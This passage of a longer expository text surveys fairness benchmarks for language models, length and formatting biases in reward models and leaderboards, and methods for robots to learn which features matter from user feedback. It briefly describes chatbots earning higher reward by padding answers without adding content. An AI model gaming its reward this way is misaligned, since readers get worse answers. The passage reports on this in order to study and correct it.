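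Their own test has 16,000 multiple-choice questions, divided equally into eight parts. In each part, half the questions call for distinguishing between groups and half call for treating them equally. Four parts concern facts, such as US law, under which a synagogue may consider only Reform Jews when hiring a director to plan its policies. The other four concern values. One question asks whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume contest with a cash prize, and its counterpart asks the same about a tiara. The test has fewer distinct situations than questions, since the legal part rewords 66 scenarios about fifteen times each.

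Wang and colleagues use two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the "different" questions on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness is

A / (A + D + E)

where A is the number of those right answers and D + E is the number of times the model singles out a group on the "equal" questions. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 "different" questions right and wrongly singles out a group on 300 "equal" ones. Both scores are 0.70. If a new instruction raises those counts to 900 and 600, difference awareness rises to 0.90 but contextual awareness falls to 0.60, because the model now sees differences everywhere.

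Ten models from five families were tested in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, which scored at least 0.95 on the established fairness tests, rarely exceeded 0.75 on either new score. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness.

The debiasing results bear most directly on the swapping method. Wang and colleagues tested four published instructions, such as one telling the model to avoid bias and stereotypes, on three of the larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, and fell most on questions of value. Some models withdrew correct facts. A model that had said women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was when told to be fair. In January 2025, Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch when asked for actors to play the last emperor of China without relying on stereotypes. Instructions that encouraged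 models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

These instructions were given to finished models, so they do not show that swapped training data caused the low scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models can often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. They had ten models, including recent ones like GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether a question called for different treatment before answering it. On the four value-based tests, this two-step method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test.

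The models were still poor at judging relevance. On the questions about affirmative action, where half of the answers should have been "equal", five models decided every time that the groups should be treated differently. On cultural appropriation, Kimi-K2.6 almost never decided that they should. A model that always expects a difference can score well on difference awareness, since that score leaves out the "equal" questions. *DART* (2026) raised accuracy from 39.0% to 68.8% by retraining, but found that gains in accuracy could make the models' written reasons more harmful, and needed a separate repair stage.

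The designers of the value-based questions also decide what matters. Wang and colleagues count affirmative action as the right answer when a minority is underrepresented in a well-paid occupation, but someone who opposes it would mark that answer wrong. The researchers acknowledge this and advise people to use whichever of the eight parts suit their purpose instead of averaging them all.

### When the user's view should not settle it

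Suppose a landlord wants software that sorts applications and puts Muslims last. Religion is essential to what this user wants. A designer who swaps religions in the training data and keeps the labels makes the tool worse for the landlord, and is right to do so, because satisfying the landlord would harm the applicants.

US federal law generally prohibits discrimination based on attributes such as race and sex, whatever an employer may prefer, according to Wang and colleagues' summary. Companies also set limits. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how the company wants its models to behave, calls human safety and human rights paramount. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that users and developers can override most of the guidelines, but only within boundaries that OpenAI sets.

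The objection is that a designer who can overrule users can misuse that power or be wrong, as Google was about the Vikings. Even well-meaning people disagree about when a system should respond to identity. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023) found in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?* that people who want language systems to adapt to identity cite social norms and cultural differences, while people who want identical behaviour worry about false assumptions, among other things.

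The case for overruling a user depends on whether someone else has a claim to equal treatment. The landlord's applicants have such a claim, but nobody has a comparable claim to an inaccurate picture of Vikings, so the user's purpose and the historical record should decide what that picture shows.

Even when a designer is right to overrule the user, training the system not to detect the attribute can be the wrong way to do it. A system that cannot distinguish religions cannot apply the exception for the synagogue, and it may fail to recognise what the landlord is asking for. A rule about which decisions may depend on religion avoids both problems, but the system then keeps information it could misuse, so someone has to check that its decisions follow the rule.

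## Length and formatting in reward models for chatbots

A chatbot can answer a question in one sentence or in six paragraphs with headings and bullet points. Unlike the landlord's sorting of applicants, neither choice wrongs a third party, so the reader's preference should normally decide. But a chatbot learns most of its habits of length and formatting from a reward model, before any particular reader uses it.

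A reward model is a neural network that scores answers. It learns from pairs of answers to the same question, each with a record of which one somebody preferred. In the usual form, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the probability that people prefer the first answer is

P = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Scores of 2 and 1 give 73%. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices. Designers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, or have it write several and show the user the one with the highest score. Either way, the reward model's errors end up in the chatbot's answers.

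### Why long answers score well

Suppose people prefer thorough answers, and thorough answers tend to be long. Their recorded choices then fit "longer is better" about as well as "more thorough is better". Length is also easier for a network to detect. If a reward model learns to favor length, a chatbot trained on its scores can earn more reward by adding words without adding content. Researchers call a feature spurious when it is associated with preferred answers in the data but doesn't make them better.

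*From Lists to Emojis* reports similar biases towards lists, links, bold text and emojis, and finds that biased examples can cause a significant bias even when they make up less than 1% of the data. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short. In *PRISM-X* (2026), chatbots fine-tuned on people's preferences wrote first answers 71 characters longer than chatbots without that training. Over whole conversations the gap was 297 characters, but there the preference could have caused the length, since people may talk for longer with a chatbot they like.

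### Causal rubrics and neutral pairs

A designer could pad each answer with extra words and label the original and padded versions a tie. That would teach the reward model to ignore padding, but every other spurious feature would have to be handled separately, and nobody has a full list of them. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) instead start with a list of what should count.

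A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is given a question with two answers and lists five attributes that should determine quality, such as accuracy or clarity. Robotics researchers use language models similarly, to mark which features of a scene matter. Gemini then rewrites the preferred answer to be worse on one attribute, or the rejected answer to be better on one, with instructions to change nothing else. Each rewrite and its original form a "causal pair", with the better version labelled as preferred.

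Rewriting changes other features too. An answer that explains more is usually longer, so causal pairs alone could still teach the network to favour length. To counter this, the software takes two answers, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither one answers the new question, so the bullet points in one of them should earn it nothing. Srivastava and colleagues call these neutral pairs. The training objective combines both kinds:

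loss = −Σ log σ(r_better − r_worse) − λ Σ ½ [log σ(r₁ − r₂) + log σ(r₂ − r₁)]

The first sum runs over the original and causal pairs, the second over the neutral pairs, and λ, which they set to 1, is the weight on the second. A neutral pair costs 0.69 if its two scores are equal and 1.13 if they are two points apart, so training pushes them together. (The published equation has the sign of the second term reversed, which would push them apart, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

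The original data came from UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model judged incorrectly or with low confidence, which left a training set about 3.5 times the original size. They compared their method, Crome, with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also mixes in answers to other questions. RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. reWordBench repeats this test after changes meant to preserve the meaning, such as paraphrases, typing errors and stray quotation marks. The table gives accuracy for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B that take both answers as input together.

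| Method | Held-out UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 74.55% | 81.22% | 59.97% |
| RRM | 75.20% | 82.54% | 64.68% |
| Crome, using Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.02% | 87.84% | 72.71% |
| Crome, using Gemma-3-27B | not given | 85.15% | 67.90% |

Most of the RewardBench gain came from safety and reasoning questions. On safety, Crome scored 87.14% and RRM scored 74.70%. On ordinary chat, all three methods scored between 97% and 98%. When each answer got its own score, as in the formula above, Crome's overall lead over RRM shrank to 2 points, and Crome was 3.3 points behind RRM on the hard chat questions.

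Srivastava and colleagues also trained Crome without neutral pairs, and with neutral pairs made in other ways. Every version with neutral pairs beat the version without them on both RewardBench and reWordBench. Pairs made using unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best method rewrote the losing answer with the winning answer's content but in its original style, and labelled the two a tie. But reWordBench has the same limitation as the test set of recoloured cups. It counts paraphrases and changes of format as harmless by construction, so a reward model can gain points by ignoring a format that some reader wanted.

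The fourth row shows the results when a different model named the attributes. Crome still beat RRM, which Srivastava and colleagues say suggests that its strength may come from the method rather than from Gemini's knowledge. But its lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench, so about half the benefit depended on which model was used. Because Gemma both named the attributes and rewrote the answers, we can't tell from this test which job it did less well.

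### When the question asks for a table

Srivastava and colleagues name length and formatting as examples of spurious attributes. In their own worked example, a user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The language model gave accuracy a weight of 0.30, completeness 0.25, clarity 0.20, format 0.15 and conciseness 0.10, so a quarter of the weight went to layout and brevity. To make a version with worse format, the model turned the table into running prose, and the training label marks the table as better.

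That label is correct because the attributes depend on the question. A fixed list of things to ignore, like the image designers' list of crops and colour shifts, would have produced the wrong label. However, the language model is given only the question and the two answers, so it can use the word "table" but not the fact that this reader always skips the introductory sentence.

Srivastava and colleagues point out that a paraphrase meant to change only spurious features can also change a causal one. The pair is then labeled a tie even though one answer has become worse. In the global warming example, an attempt to make the rejected answer more concise also removed the table's header row, and the rewrite failed the automatic check. They therefore prefer unrelated questions, which require no further rewriting.

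Causal attributes also influence spurious ones, as when a fuller explanation makes an answer longer. Their theorem shows that the error in the learned weights grows only slowly with the number of spurious attributes, but it assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one, which is routinely false for length.

Labeling two answers a tie when they are paired with an unrelated question assumes little. Srivastava and colleagues write that it teaches the model to reward bullet points "only if the content of the answer is relevant to the query". Labeling a table and a prose version of the same relevant answer a tie would assume much more, namely that no reader has a reason to prefer either.

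### Taking length out of the rankings

People who rank chatbots have the same problem. AlpacaEval gives 805 instructions to a chatbot and to a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and a judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the answers. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the chatbot's answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that length easily changes the win rate. The baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when they told it to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

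Their remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's choice from three terms:

P(win) = σ( m + φ · tanh(d/s) + i )

Here m is the chatbot's strength relative to the baseline, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, φ is the effect of length on the judge, and i allows for the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function flattens out, so a large difference in length has little more effect than a moderate one. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. If m is −0.4, φ is 1, d/s is 0.8 and i is 0, the judge prefers the chatbot's longer answers 57% of the time, and the adjusted win rate is 40%.

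With the adjustment, the baseline model's scores ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise and detailed instructions. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose twenty places. Openly available models trained on human feedback lost the most. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from two anonymous chatbots, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models in common the improvement was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

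The closer correlation with Arena's ranking suggests that GPT-4 valued length more than Arena's voters did. The voters may still have valued length too, since Arena did not adjust its ranking for length at the time.

The adjustment also has technical problems. Hu et al. (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that length affects judgements through the amount of information in the answer, so adjusting for length can also remove some credit for substance. They propose comparing answers of similar length instead. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both long and short answers from every chatbot, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a chatbot never writes short answers, its adjusted score is partly a guess about how they would have been judged.

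Chatbot Arena adopted a similar adjustment for human votes. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, which ran the leaderboard, added four features to its Bradley–Terry regression: length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers by their sum, then put the results on a common scale. Before scaling, answers of 20 and 40 tokens (word fragments) differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 differ by only 0.02. Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with many lists also tend to be long.

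The table shows how some of the ranks moved in August 2024.

| Chatbot | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

LMSYS warns that length may go together with real quality, for instance when a chatbot writes out its reasoning on a hard problem. The list of features has kept growing anyway. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by LMArena (now Arena), adds emojis and how positive or negative the answer sounds. It also warns that a positive tone may be correlated with better answers.

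### What readers reward

The best recent evidence on readers comes from *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which reanalysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people. Each person held several conversations and scored up to four chatbots' answers to the same opening message on a 100-point scale. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a score 5.56 points higher, and a similar increase in lists and headings with a score 1.93 points higher. But the answers came from chatbots of late 2023 and had a median length of only 57 words, so people who preferred longer answers may well still find 600 words too long.

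Participants also disagreed about length, which an average doesn't show. In written comments, Chen and colleagues' software detected requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer ones from 24%. Both figures are probably too low, since the software missed most indirect requests. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. On the fitted line, the weight is 6.16 points lower for someone who made such a request in every other conversation than for someone who made none, enough to cancel the average preference for length.

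They also estimated how much the weight on length varies from person to person. The average weight is 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, as the statistical model assumes, about 9% of people prefer the shorter answer, other things being equal.

There is less evidence on tables and tone. Participants who mentioned formatting in their comments seemed to give lists and headings more weight, but the estimate is too uncertain to rely on.

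### A misleading proxy can still matter

People who call length spurious may mean that it should not be used as a measure of quality, so a padded answer should not beat a better one by being longer. They may also mean that length does not matter to the reader. The AlpacaEval results support the first claim, and Chen and colleagues' ratings count against the second.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. A ranking of content should leave out speed because how fast an answer appears doesn't indicate whether it is right. Adjusting for speed doesn't imply that users don't mind waiting.

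An adjustment made for the first reason can still act as if the second were true. Let a reader's satisfaction be

q + w × L

where q is the quality of the content, L is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and w is the weight this reader puts on length. A terse chatbot has a q of 1.0 and a wordy one 1.2. Someone who likes long answers, with w at 0.3, gets 1.0 from the terse chatbot and 1.5 from the wordy one. Someone reading on a phone between meetings, with w at −0.5, gets 1.0 and 0.7. The adjusted ranking compares 1.0 with 1.2 and puts the wordy chatbot first. This is correct as a ranking of content. As advice to the person with the phone it is wrong, because removing the length term amounts to setting w to zero for everybody.

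On a leaderboard, the adjustment does little harm, since LMSYS published the ranks with and without it and readers could compare them. In a reward model, the same adjustment changes what the chatbot writes. If training teaches the model to give equal scores to a two-sentence answer and a two-page answer with the same facts, the reward does not favour the one the reader wanted. A length penalty, another remedy that Srivastava and colleagues mention, favours short answers even for readers who want detail.

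Based on the equation, a better approach may be to estimate quality separately from length and then add back each reader's own w, but w is hard to estimate. When Chen and colleagues estimated it from people's ratings, with a median of six conversations per person, the estimates from two halves of the same person's conversations were almost unrelated. Personal information of any kind improved predictions of which answer someone would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11.

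Work on personalised reward models also gives mixed results. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) found that some participants preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Guessing preferences from a description of the person can also get them wrong. In the simulated data of *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025), the preferred answers for a persona described as an AI professor were noticeably longer, perhaps because the judging model assumed that professors want every detail, though a busy professor might not.

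People's own comments about length were more useful than the broad priorities they had stated beforehand, such as factuality or creativity. The relative importance of those priorities to a person did not predict how much length counted. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest testing direct questions about length and other visible properties. Readers can also state a preference in the request, by asking for two sentences or a table, but a reward model's score can reflect this only if its training lets length and format affect the score.

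## The glass mug: asking the user which features matter

A reader who wants a two-sentence answer knows to ask for one, but someone whose household robot has just crashed into the coffee table may not know which feature of the scene caused the crash. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method in which software finds a likely cause and the user decides whether that feature should matter.

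In the paper's main example, a factory has trained a robot on ceramic and metal mugs. A user at home tells it "get my mug", the mug is glass, and the robot crashes. The designers could use augmentation to teach it to ignore material, by copying its actions for ceramic mugs onto pictures of glass ones. That would suit a user who handles all mugs alike. But another user may think of a glass vessel as a cup and say "my mug" to mean the ceramic one, in which case the robot should leave the glass one alone. Whether material is incidental therefore depends on the user, and the designers cannot tell from the words "get my mug" which user is speaking.

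### From a crash to a question

The process starts when the user reports a failure and gives one demonstration of the right behaviour in the same scene. The software then edits the picture of the starting scene, changing features such as an object's colour or shape, and runs the robot's policy on each edited version. It looks for the smallest edit after which the robot would have acted as the user did:

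minimise Σ 1[φᵢⱼ ≠ φ′ᵢⱼ]

subject to |a′ₜ − aₜ| < ε at every step t

Here φᵢⱼ is feature j of object i in the real scene, such as the colour of the mug, and φ′ᵢⱼ is the same feature in the edited scene. The sum counts the features that differ. The user's action at step t is aₜ, the robot's action at that step in the edited scene is a′ₜ, and ε is the largest difference allowed between the two actions.

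Suppose the mug is blue glass and stands near the coffee table. If the software turns the mug white, the robot still crashes. If the software removes the table, the arm swings through the empty space and misses the mug. If the software changes the glass to ceramic, every movement matches the user's to within ε. This last edit changes only one feature, so it is better than making the mug white ceramic, which would also work but changes two.

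The robot's behaviour in the edited scene is a counterfactual demonstration, which shows what the robot would have done if one thing had been different. The software shows the user this demonstration beside the crash, identifies material as the difference, and asks whether material should affect the task. If the user says no, the software makes copies of the user's demonstration with the mug in every material available to it, keeps the actions the same, and retrains the robot on the copies and the original. If the user says yes, it retrains the robot on the original alone. The cycle repeats until the user stops reporting failures.

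Unlike the designer who recoloured the cup, the software starts with a person's actions in the real scene. It copies those actions only to versions of the scene that differ in features the person has called irrelevant.

### How well people answered

Before the main study, Peng and colleagues ran a pilot to see whether users needed the counterfactual. Five people tried to pick out the relevant features unaided in VIMA, a simulated tabletop where a robot arm moves objects that come in 29 shapes and 81 colours. Over five tasks each, none did better than chance.

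Two of the five selected too many features. When the task was to put the flower on the pan, only the shapes mattered, but they also ticked the colours because they were unsure how colour would affect the robot. The other three selected too few. When the task was to put an object on the blue pan, they ticked the target's colour but not its shape. They could see a pan in front of them and did not consider that the blue target might be a different object next time.

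These two mistakes have very different consequences if the answers control augmentation. If a user ticks colour unnecessarily, the software leaves colour alone, so the robot may need more demonstrations. If a user doesn't tick shape, the software can replace the pan with bowls and boxes while copying the action, which teaches the robot to put things on anything blue. Five people are too few to say which mistake is more common, but the dangerous one, leaving shape unticked, came from an ordinary habit of taking the present scene for granted.

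In the main study, 20 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each worked through 12 tasks in three simulated environments, giving 240 responses. In every task something had changed since the robot's training, which could be an object's colour, the addition of a new object, or something the software had no feature for, such as the goal's location. Participants watched the robot fail and named the cause, then saw a counterfactual and answered the same questions. They identified the cause significantly more often with counterfactuals in all three environments (p < .001), and the gain was largest in VIMA, which had the most features to choose from.

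That result should be discounted somewhat. The paper calls the study between-subjects, which would mean different people answered with and without the counterfactual, yet it describes showing the counterfactual after the first answer. If the same people answered twice, part of the gain could come from a second try. The counterfactual also gives away most of the answer, because it shows the one thing that differs. That is its purpose, but it makes naming the cause much easier than judging whether the cause should matter.

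For some tasks, Peng and colleagues gave participants a goal that depended on the changed feature, such as going to the blue object. When the counterfactual then showed the robot going to a red object, participants correctly rejected it 79% of the time. This is the figure that bears on judging relevance, and by the study's design it rests on about 80 of the 240 responses. Participants answered quite differently when the goal did not depend on the feature (p < .001), so they were paying attention to the goal and not just agreeing with whatever the software proposed.

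In the other 21% of cases, they accepted a change that mattered. In a real deployment, each of these answers would cause the demonstrations to be augmented with every colour, and a user who wanted the blue object would get a robot that goes to an object of any colour. The study does not measure this effect. In its retraining experiment, more accurate answers led to better robots from the same demonstrations, but the experiment used only tasks where the changed feature was incidental.

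The researchers also assigned participants their goals, and a program supplied the demonstrations. Someone told to go to the blue object can check the word "blue" before answering, whereas the owner of the glass mug has only the request "get my mug" and their own understanding of it.

### What the search cannot find

The designers still choose the list of features the software can ask about, and the software needs an image editor that can draw those features convincingly. Peng and colleagues assume that the list includes some of the features that affect the robot's behaviour, and they acknowledge that even this may be hard to ensure in a cluttered home. A list of shapes and colours, for example, would omit the heat of the tea in the blue cups. Users can also accept only one colour or all of them, so they cannot say that blue and green are fine but red is not.

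A longer list makes the search slower, since the software tries the edits one by one. With four objects on the VIMA table, each with 29 shapes and 81 colours, there are 432 ways to change one feature and about 79,000 ways to change two. Peng and colleagues suggest learning from earlier tasks which edits to try first.

The method also depends on the user seeing something go wrong. In the household where the red-handled knife must stay out of the dishwasher, a robot might load it neatly with the rest. The owner would have nothing to report that evening because the rust appears weeks later.

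The search also cannot find a feature that the robot already ignores. This limit follows from the equation, although Peng and colleagues do not discuss it. Suppose the factory has recoloured cups during training, so the robot carries every cup at speed 1.0. The user sees it rush off with a blue cup of tea, reports a failure, and demonstrates a speed of 0.4. The software turns the cup red, then green, then white, but the robot's speed stays at 1.0, which is 0.6 too fast. Adding a colour change to a larger edit does not help either, because it raises the count of changed features by one without changing what the robot does. The smallest successful edit will therefore never include colour.

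The search may then find nothing or find the wrong feature. If the robot has learned to carry soup bowls at 0.4, turning the cup into a soup bowl satisfies the constraint, and the software asks the user whether the type of vessel matters. The user's slow demonstration still goes into the retraining data, but nothing marks colour as the reason for it.

The method corrects a robot that responds to something its user considers irrelevant, as with the glass mug. It doesn't help when the robot ignores something its user cares about, which is the mistake careless augmentation causes. Colour can come up in the search only if the user starts using the robot before the factory has trained it to ignore colour.

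### Ticking features on a list

Other researchers ask people about features before anything fails. Their evidence is more encouraging than the five-person pilot's, mainly because they asked easier questions.

For *Human-Driven Feature Selection for a Robotic Agent Learning Classification Tasks from Demonstration* (2018), Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz asked 30 people on a university campus to help a robot sort groceries into produce, snacks, tins and jars, and drinks. The robot recorded 84 features. Ten people ticked the features it should use, ten ticked the features it should ignore, and ten chose three example objects for each category. The last group then also ticked features to use or to ignore. One person's data had to be left out, so the analysis covers 29 people.

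With only 12 training pictures, the features people had ticked as useful gave significantly better sorting than the features a statistical procedure selected. The procedure's features were no better than using all 84. With 100 pictures, the procedure caught up. People's knowledge helped most when examples were scarce, as they usually are when someone teaches a robot at home.

People who ticked which features to use produced significantly better sorting than people who ticked which to ignore, with both 12 and 100 pictures. Bullard and colleagues leave the reason to future work. People may be able to name the few things they look at when sorting groceries, but have no clear end to the list of things they disregard. Augmentation needs a list of features to ignore, so this result is a warning for any system that asks users to supply one.

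Sorting groceries was also an easy test. By a count of the published list, 70 of the 84 features describe the object's location, the robot's posture (such as its elbow angle) or the noise in the room, and 14 describe the object itself. Anyone who realised that the first three have nothing to do with whether something is a snack could rule out most of the list. The right answer was the same for everybody, so the study did not test whether people can identify features that matter only to them.

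In a follow-up survey, 48 people ticked features for three other tasks. Their choices came close to the sets that earlier researchers had validated for playing Pac-Man and for steering a robot through a crowd, but not to the set for telling fire from smoke in thermal images. The useful features in that task included the skewness of pixel intensities. Bullard and colleagues conclude that people can select features only when the features mean something to them. This limits what a designer can gain by lengthening the list, because many quantities a robot measures have no everyday name.

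### Marking what matters while demonstrating

With a list, people have to think about features in the abstract. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), they instead stick small printed markers on the objects that matter before demonstrating, then say what they are attending to, such as "pick up the cup", while guiding the robot. The paper's motivating example is a robot that always sees the cup beside a bowl and so learns to reach for the space next to the bowl.

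The software draws a box around every object the user has marked or mentioned and blacks out the rest of the image. This is a relevance mask applied to pixels. The robot learns its policy from the masked images and also learns to output the positions of the markers. A second network then learns to extract the same information from the unmasked images, so the user can remove the markers after training.

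In the user study, ten people taught a robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. Each had five minutes to teach with markers and speech and five minutes to teach by demonstration alone. They gave about nine demonstrations with markers and speech and about eleven without. Dai and colleagues pooled the demonstrations, then trained one robot on 13 of the marked ones and another on 15 of the plain ones. They tested both robots in nine arrangements of the table and repeated the whole procedure three times. The robot trained on marked demonstrations succeeded more than 77% of the time, while the other succeeded about 40% of the time.

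Eight of the ten participants had used robots before, so they may have had a better idea than most people of what a robot needs to know. Some of the gain may come from the markers' precise position readings rather than the choice of objects. Dai and colleagues credit those readings with helping the robot grasp and release the cup more accurately. The robot trained on plain demonstrations failed to pick up the cup in 48% of tests, compared with 15% for the one trained with markers.

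The task also had an obvious answer, the cup and the coffee machine. Dai and colleagues accept that in a task with many parts people could forget an essential object or mention an irrelevant one, and they suggest that the robot could prompt them. Forgetting does more harm here than in the method with the glass mug, where the software leaves a feature alone unless the user releases it. In CIVIL, anything the user doesn't mention disappears from the training images.

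Marking an object also doesn't show which of its properties matter. The box around a mug includes its colour, shape and material, so the robot still has to work out from the demonstrations whether it matters that the mug is glass. Speech brings back the designers' vocabulary, because the software in the study matched what people said to a prepared list of descriptions of the objects on the table.

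*Multimodal Robot Programming by Demonstration* (Ajaykumar and Huang, 2023) gives some idea of what people mention without being asked about features. In the study, 11 people talked aloud while guiding a robot through six tasks, such as stacking and pouring. They described where the gripper should be relative to an object, how fast to move, what to avoid hitting and how much care to take. One said, "Lower the object very carefully". Some gave reasons, for instance that they wanted to close the gripper without knocking over the boxes. The study is small and reports examples, without counts, but the remarks suggest what speech can add and leave out. Somebody carrying tea might well say "slowly" without adding that the cup is hot, or that the blue cups are the hot ones.

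### What happens to the features nobody mentions

People rarely list everything they care about, so a system that learns from their explanations needs a rule for the features they leave out. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) treats a feature's omission as evidence that it didn't matter. If someone says they prefer one mushroom to another because of its colour and smell, the software infers that no other feature mattered to that choice. It then augments the data by swapping the other features between the two mushrooms and keeping the recorded preference.

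The mushrooms in the experiments have six features. If the user says that two of them matter and the mushrooms being compared differ in the other four, there are 15 ways to swap some or all of those four, so one answer yields 15 extra comparisons. This is the method's appeal, but it also multiplies mistakes. Suppose the user also wanted a light mushroom but didn't think to say so. Eight of the 15 extra comparisons swap the weights, and any of those eight may be mislabeled.

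*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* distinguishes two ways to interpret a feature that the user doesn't mention. The feature may be irrelevant in general, or irrelevant only to the choice between the two values shown. Under the first interpretation, the software could set the mushrooms' weight to any value. The paper adopts the second and swaps only the two weights that the user saw. This is more cautious, because a person who ignores a difference of ten grams may still care about a difference of a kilogram.

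In a study with 36 people, this method learned more accurate reward functions from fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning, especially when only a few features mattered. Adding a description did not make the task significantly harder, more frustrating or slower than just choosing a mushroom, though with 12 people in each group the study could have detected only a fairly large difference. People who compared the mushrooms feature by feature, without giving a description, found the task harder and took longer. Describing what matters is easier than going through a list, but it relies on people mentioning everything that matters, and three of the five people in the VIMA pilot left something out.

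Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use stated reasons in a less literal way. In their example, a person always prefers a large red box to a small blue one, so a reward model cannot tell whether size or colour is the attraction. The person adds "because it is larger". A language encoder turns the reason into a direction in the model's internal space, and the software splits each option's score into a part along that direction, r∥, and a remainder, r⊥. Training makes r∥ account for the choice and, in the stricter of two versions, adds the penalty

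(r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))²

If the remainder is 0.8 for the red box and 0.2 for the blue one, the penalty is 0.36, and it is zero only when the two remainders are equal. Colour then adds nothing to the model's explanation of the preference.

They tested this in simulation with cubes whose size and colour always went together in training, then swapped the colours. On the task of picking up the larger cube, a reward model trained without reasons chose correctly 54% of the time, or 60% if it had also trained on a second task. The stricter version, trained with reasons, chose correctly 82% of the time. It scored 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, which matters because people will not explain every choice. But with four training tasks, the stricter version scored 86% at pulling the larger cube, while a model without reasons scored about 91%.

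Software generated every reason in that test, and all of them were true. Hwang and colleagues say that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect. They can also be incomplete. Someone who wants a large box, but would also prefer a red one, might give only size as their reason. That reason is true, but the stricter version then penalises the model for learning the colour preference. The looser version lets other features contribute as long as the stated one contributes more, and Hwang and colleagues recommend it when a choice could have many reasons.

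### Preferences on loan

Some designers still decide in advance which features matter. *In-context Robot Learning Made Simple* (2026), which describes robots that learn from a video of a person, lists lighting, background colours and other objects among the things a robot should ignore. Other papers, including *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), describe better-targeted questions that direct the user's attention to features the demonstrations neglected.

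The newer studies share a weakness with the glass mug study, in that participants usually work from a preference they were given. The mushroom study taught people to calculate a tastiness score from a formula and then asked which mushroom they preferred. *CRED* (2026), which designs scenes for people to compare, told its 25 participants that a robot could cross grass but might use more energy doing so. Those instructions were chosen to define the correct reward. *Asking Smarter Questions* first showed participants three robot movements selected under a reward the researchers had fixed.

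This is reasonable, because researchers can score what a robot has learned only if they know the right answer, and they know it only if they chose it. But it means these experiments measure how well people can apply a preference they have just read or watched. People may do better with their own preferences because they have had them for years, or worse because nobody has put those preferences into words for them. Researchers could test this by letting people answer for themselves, training a robot on the answers, and asking a few weeks later whether they would still give the same ones.

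## Distance to the laptop: variation the demonstrator did not intend

People also vary features without meaning to. Suppose someone teaches a robot to carry coffee across a cluttered table by guiding its arm through the movement several times. They want the robot to stay well away from a laptop on the table, but they are concentrating on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the cup passes the laptop at 10 centimetres on one run and at 40 on the next.

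Merker, Walker and Bobu open *Robots That Know What to Ask* with a case like this. A standard learner treats a widely varying feature as unimportant, which is the same inference roboticists used to find the constraints in a chess move. Here the inference is wrong, and the robot later keeps the cup upright but carries it uncomfortably close to the laptop. The learner inferred that the distance was incidental from its spread in the recordings, although nobody had chosen to vary it or called it incidental.

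### Attention and weight

Value learners usually assume that a demonstrator picks movements partly at random but favours those with a higher reward. Merker and colleagues add a number for how much attention the person pays to each feature:

P(τ) ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ) )

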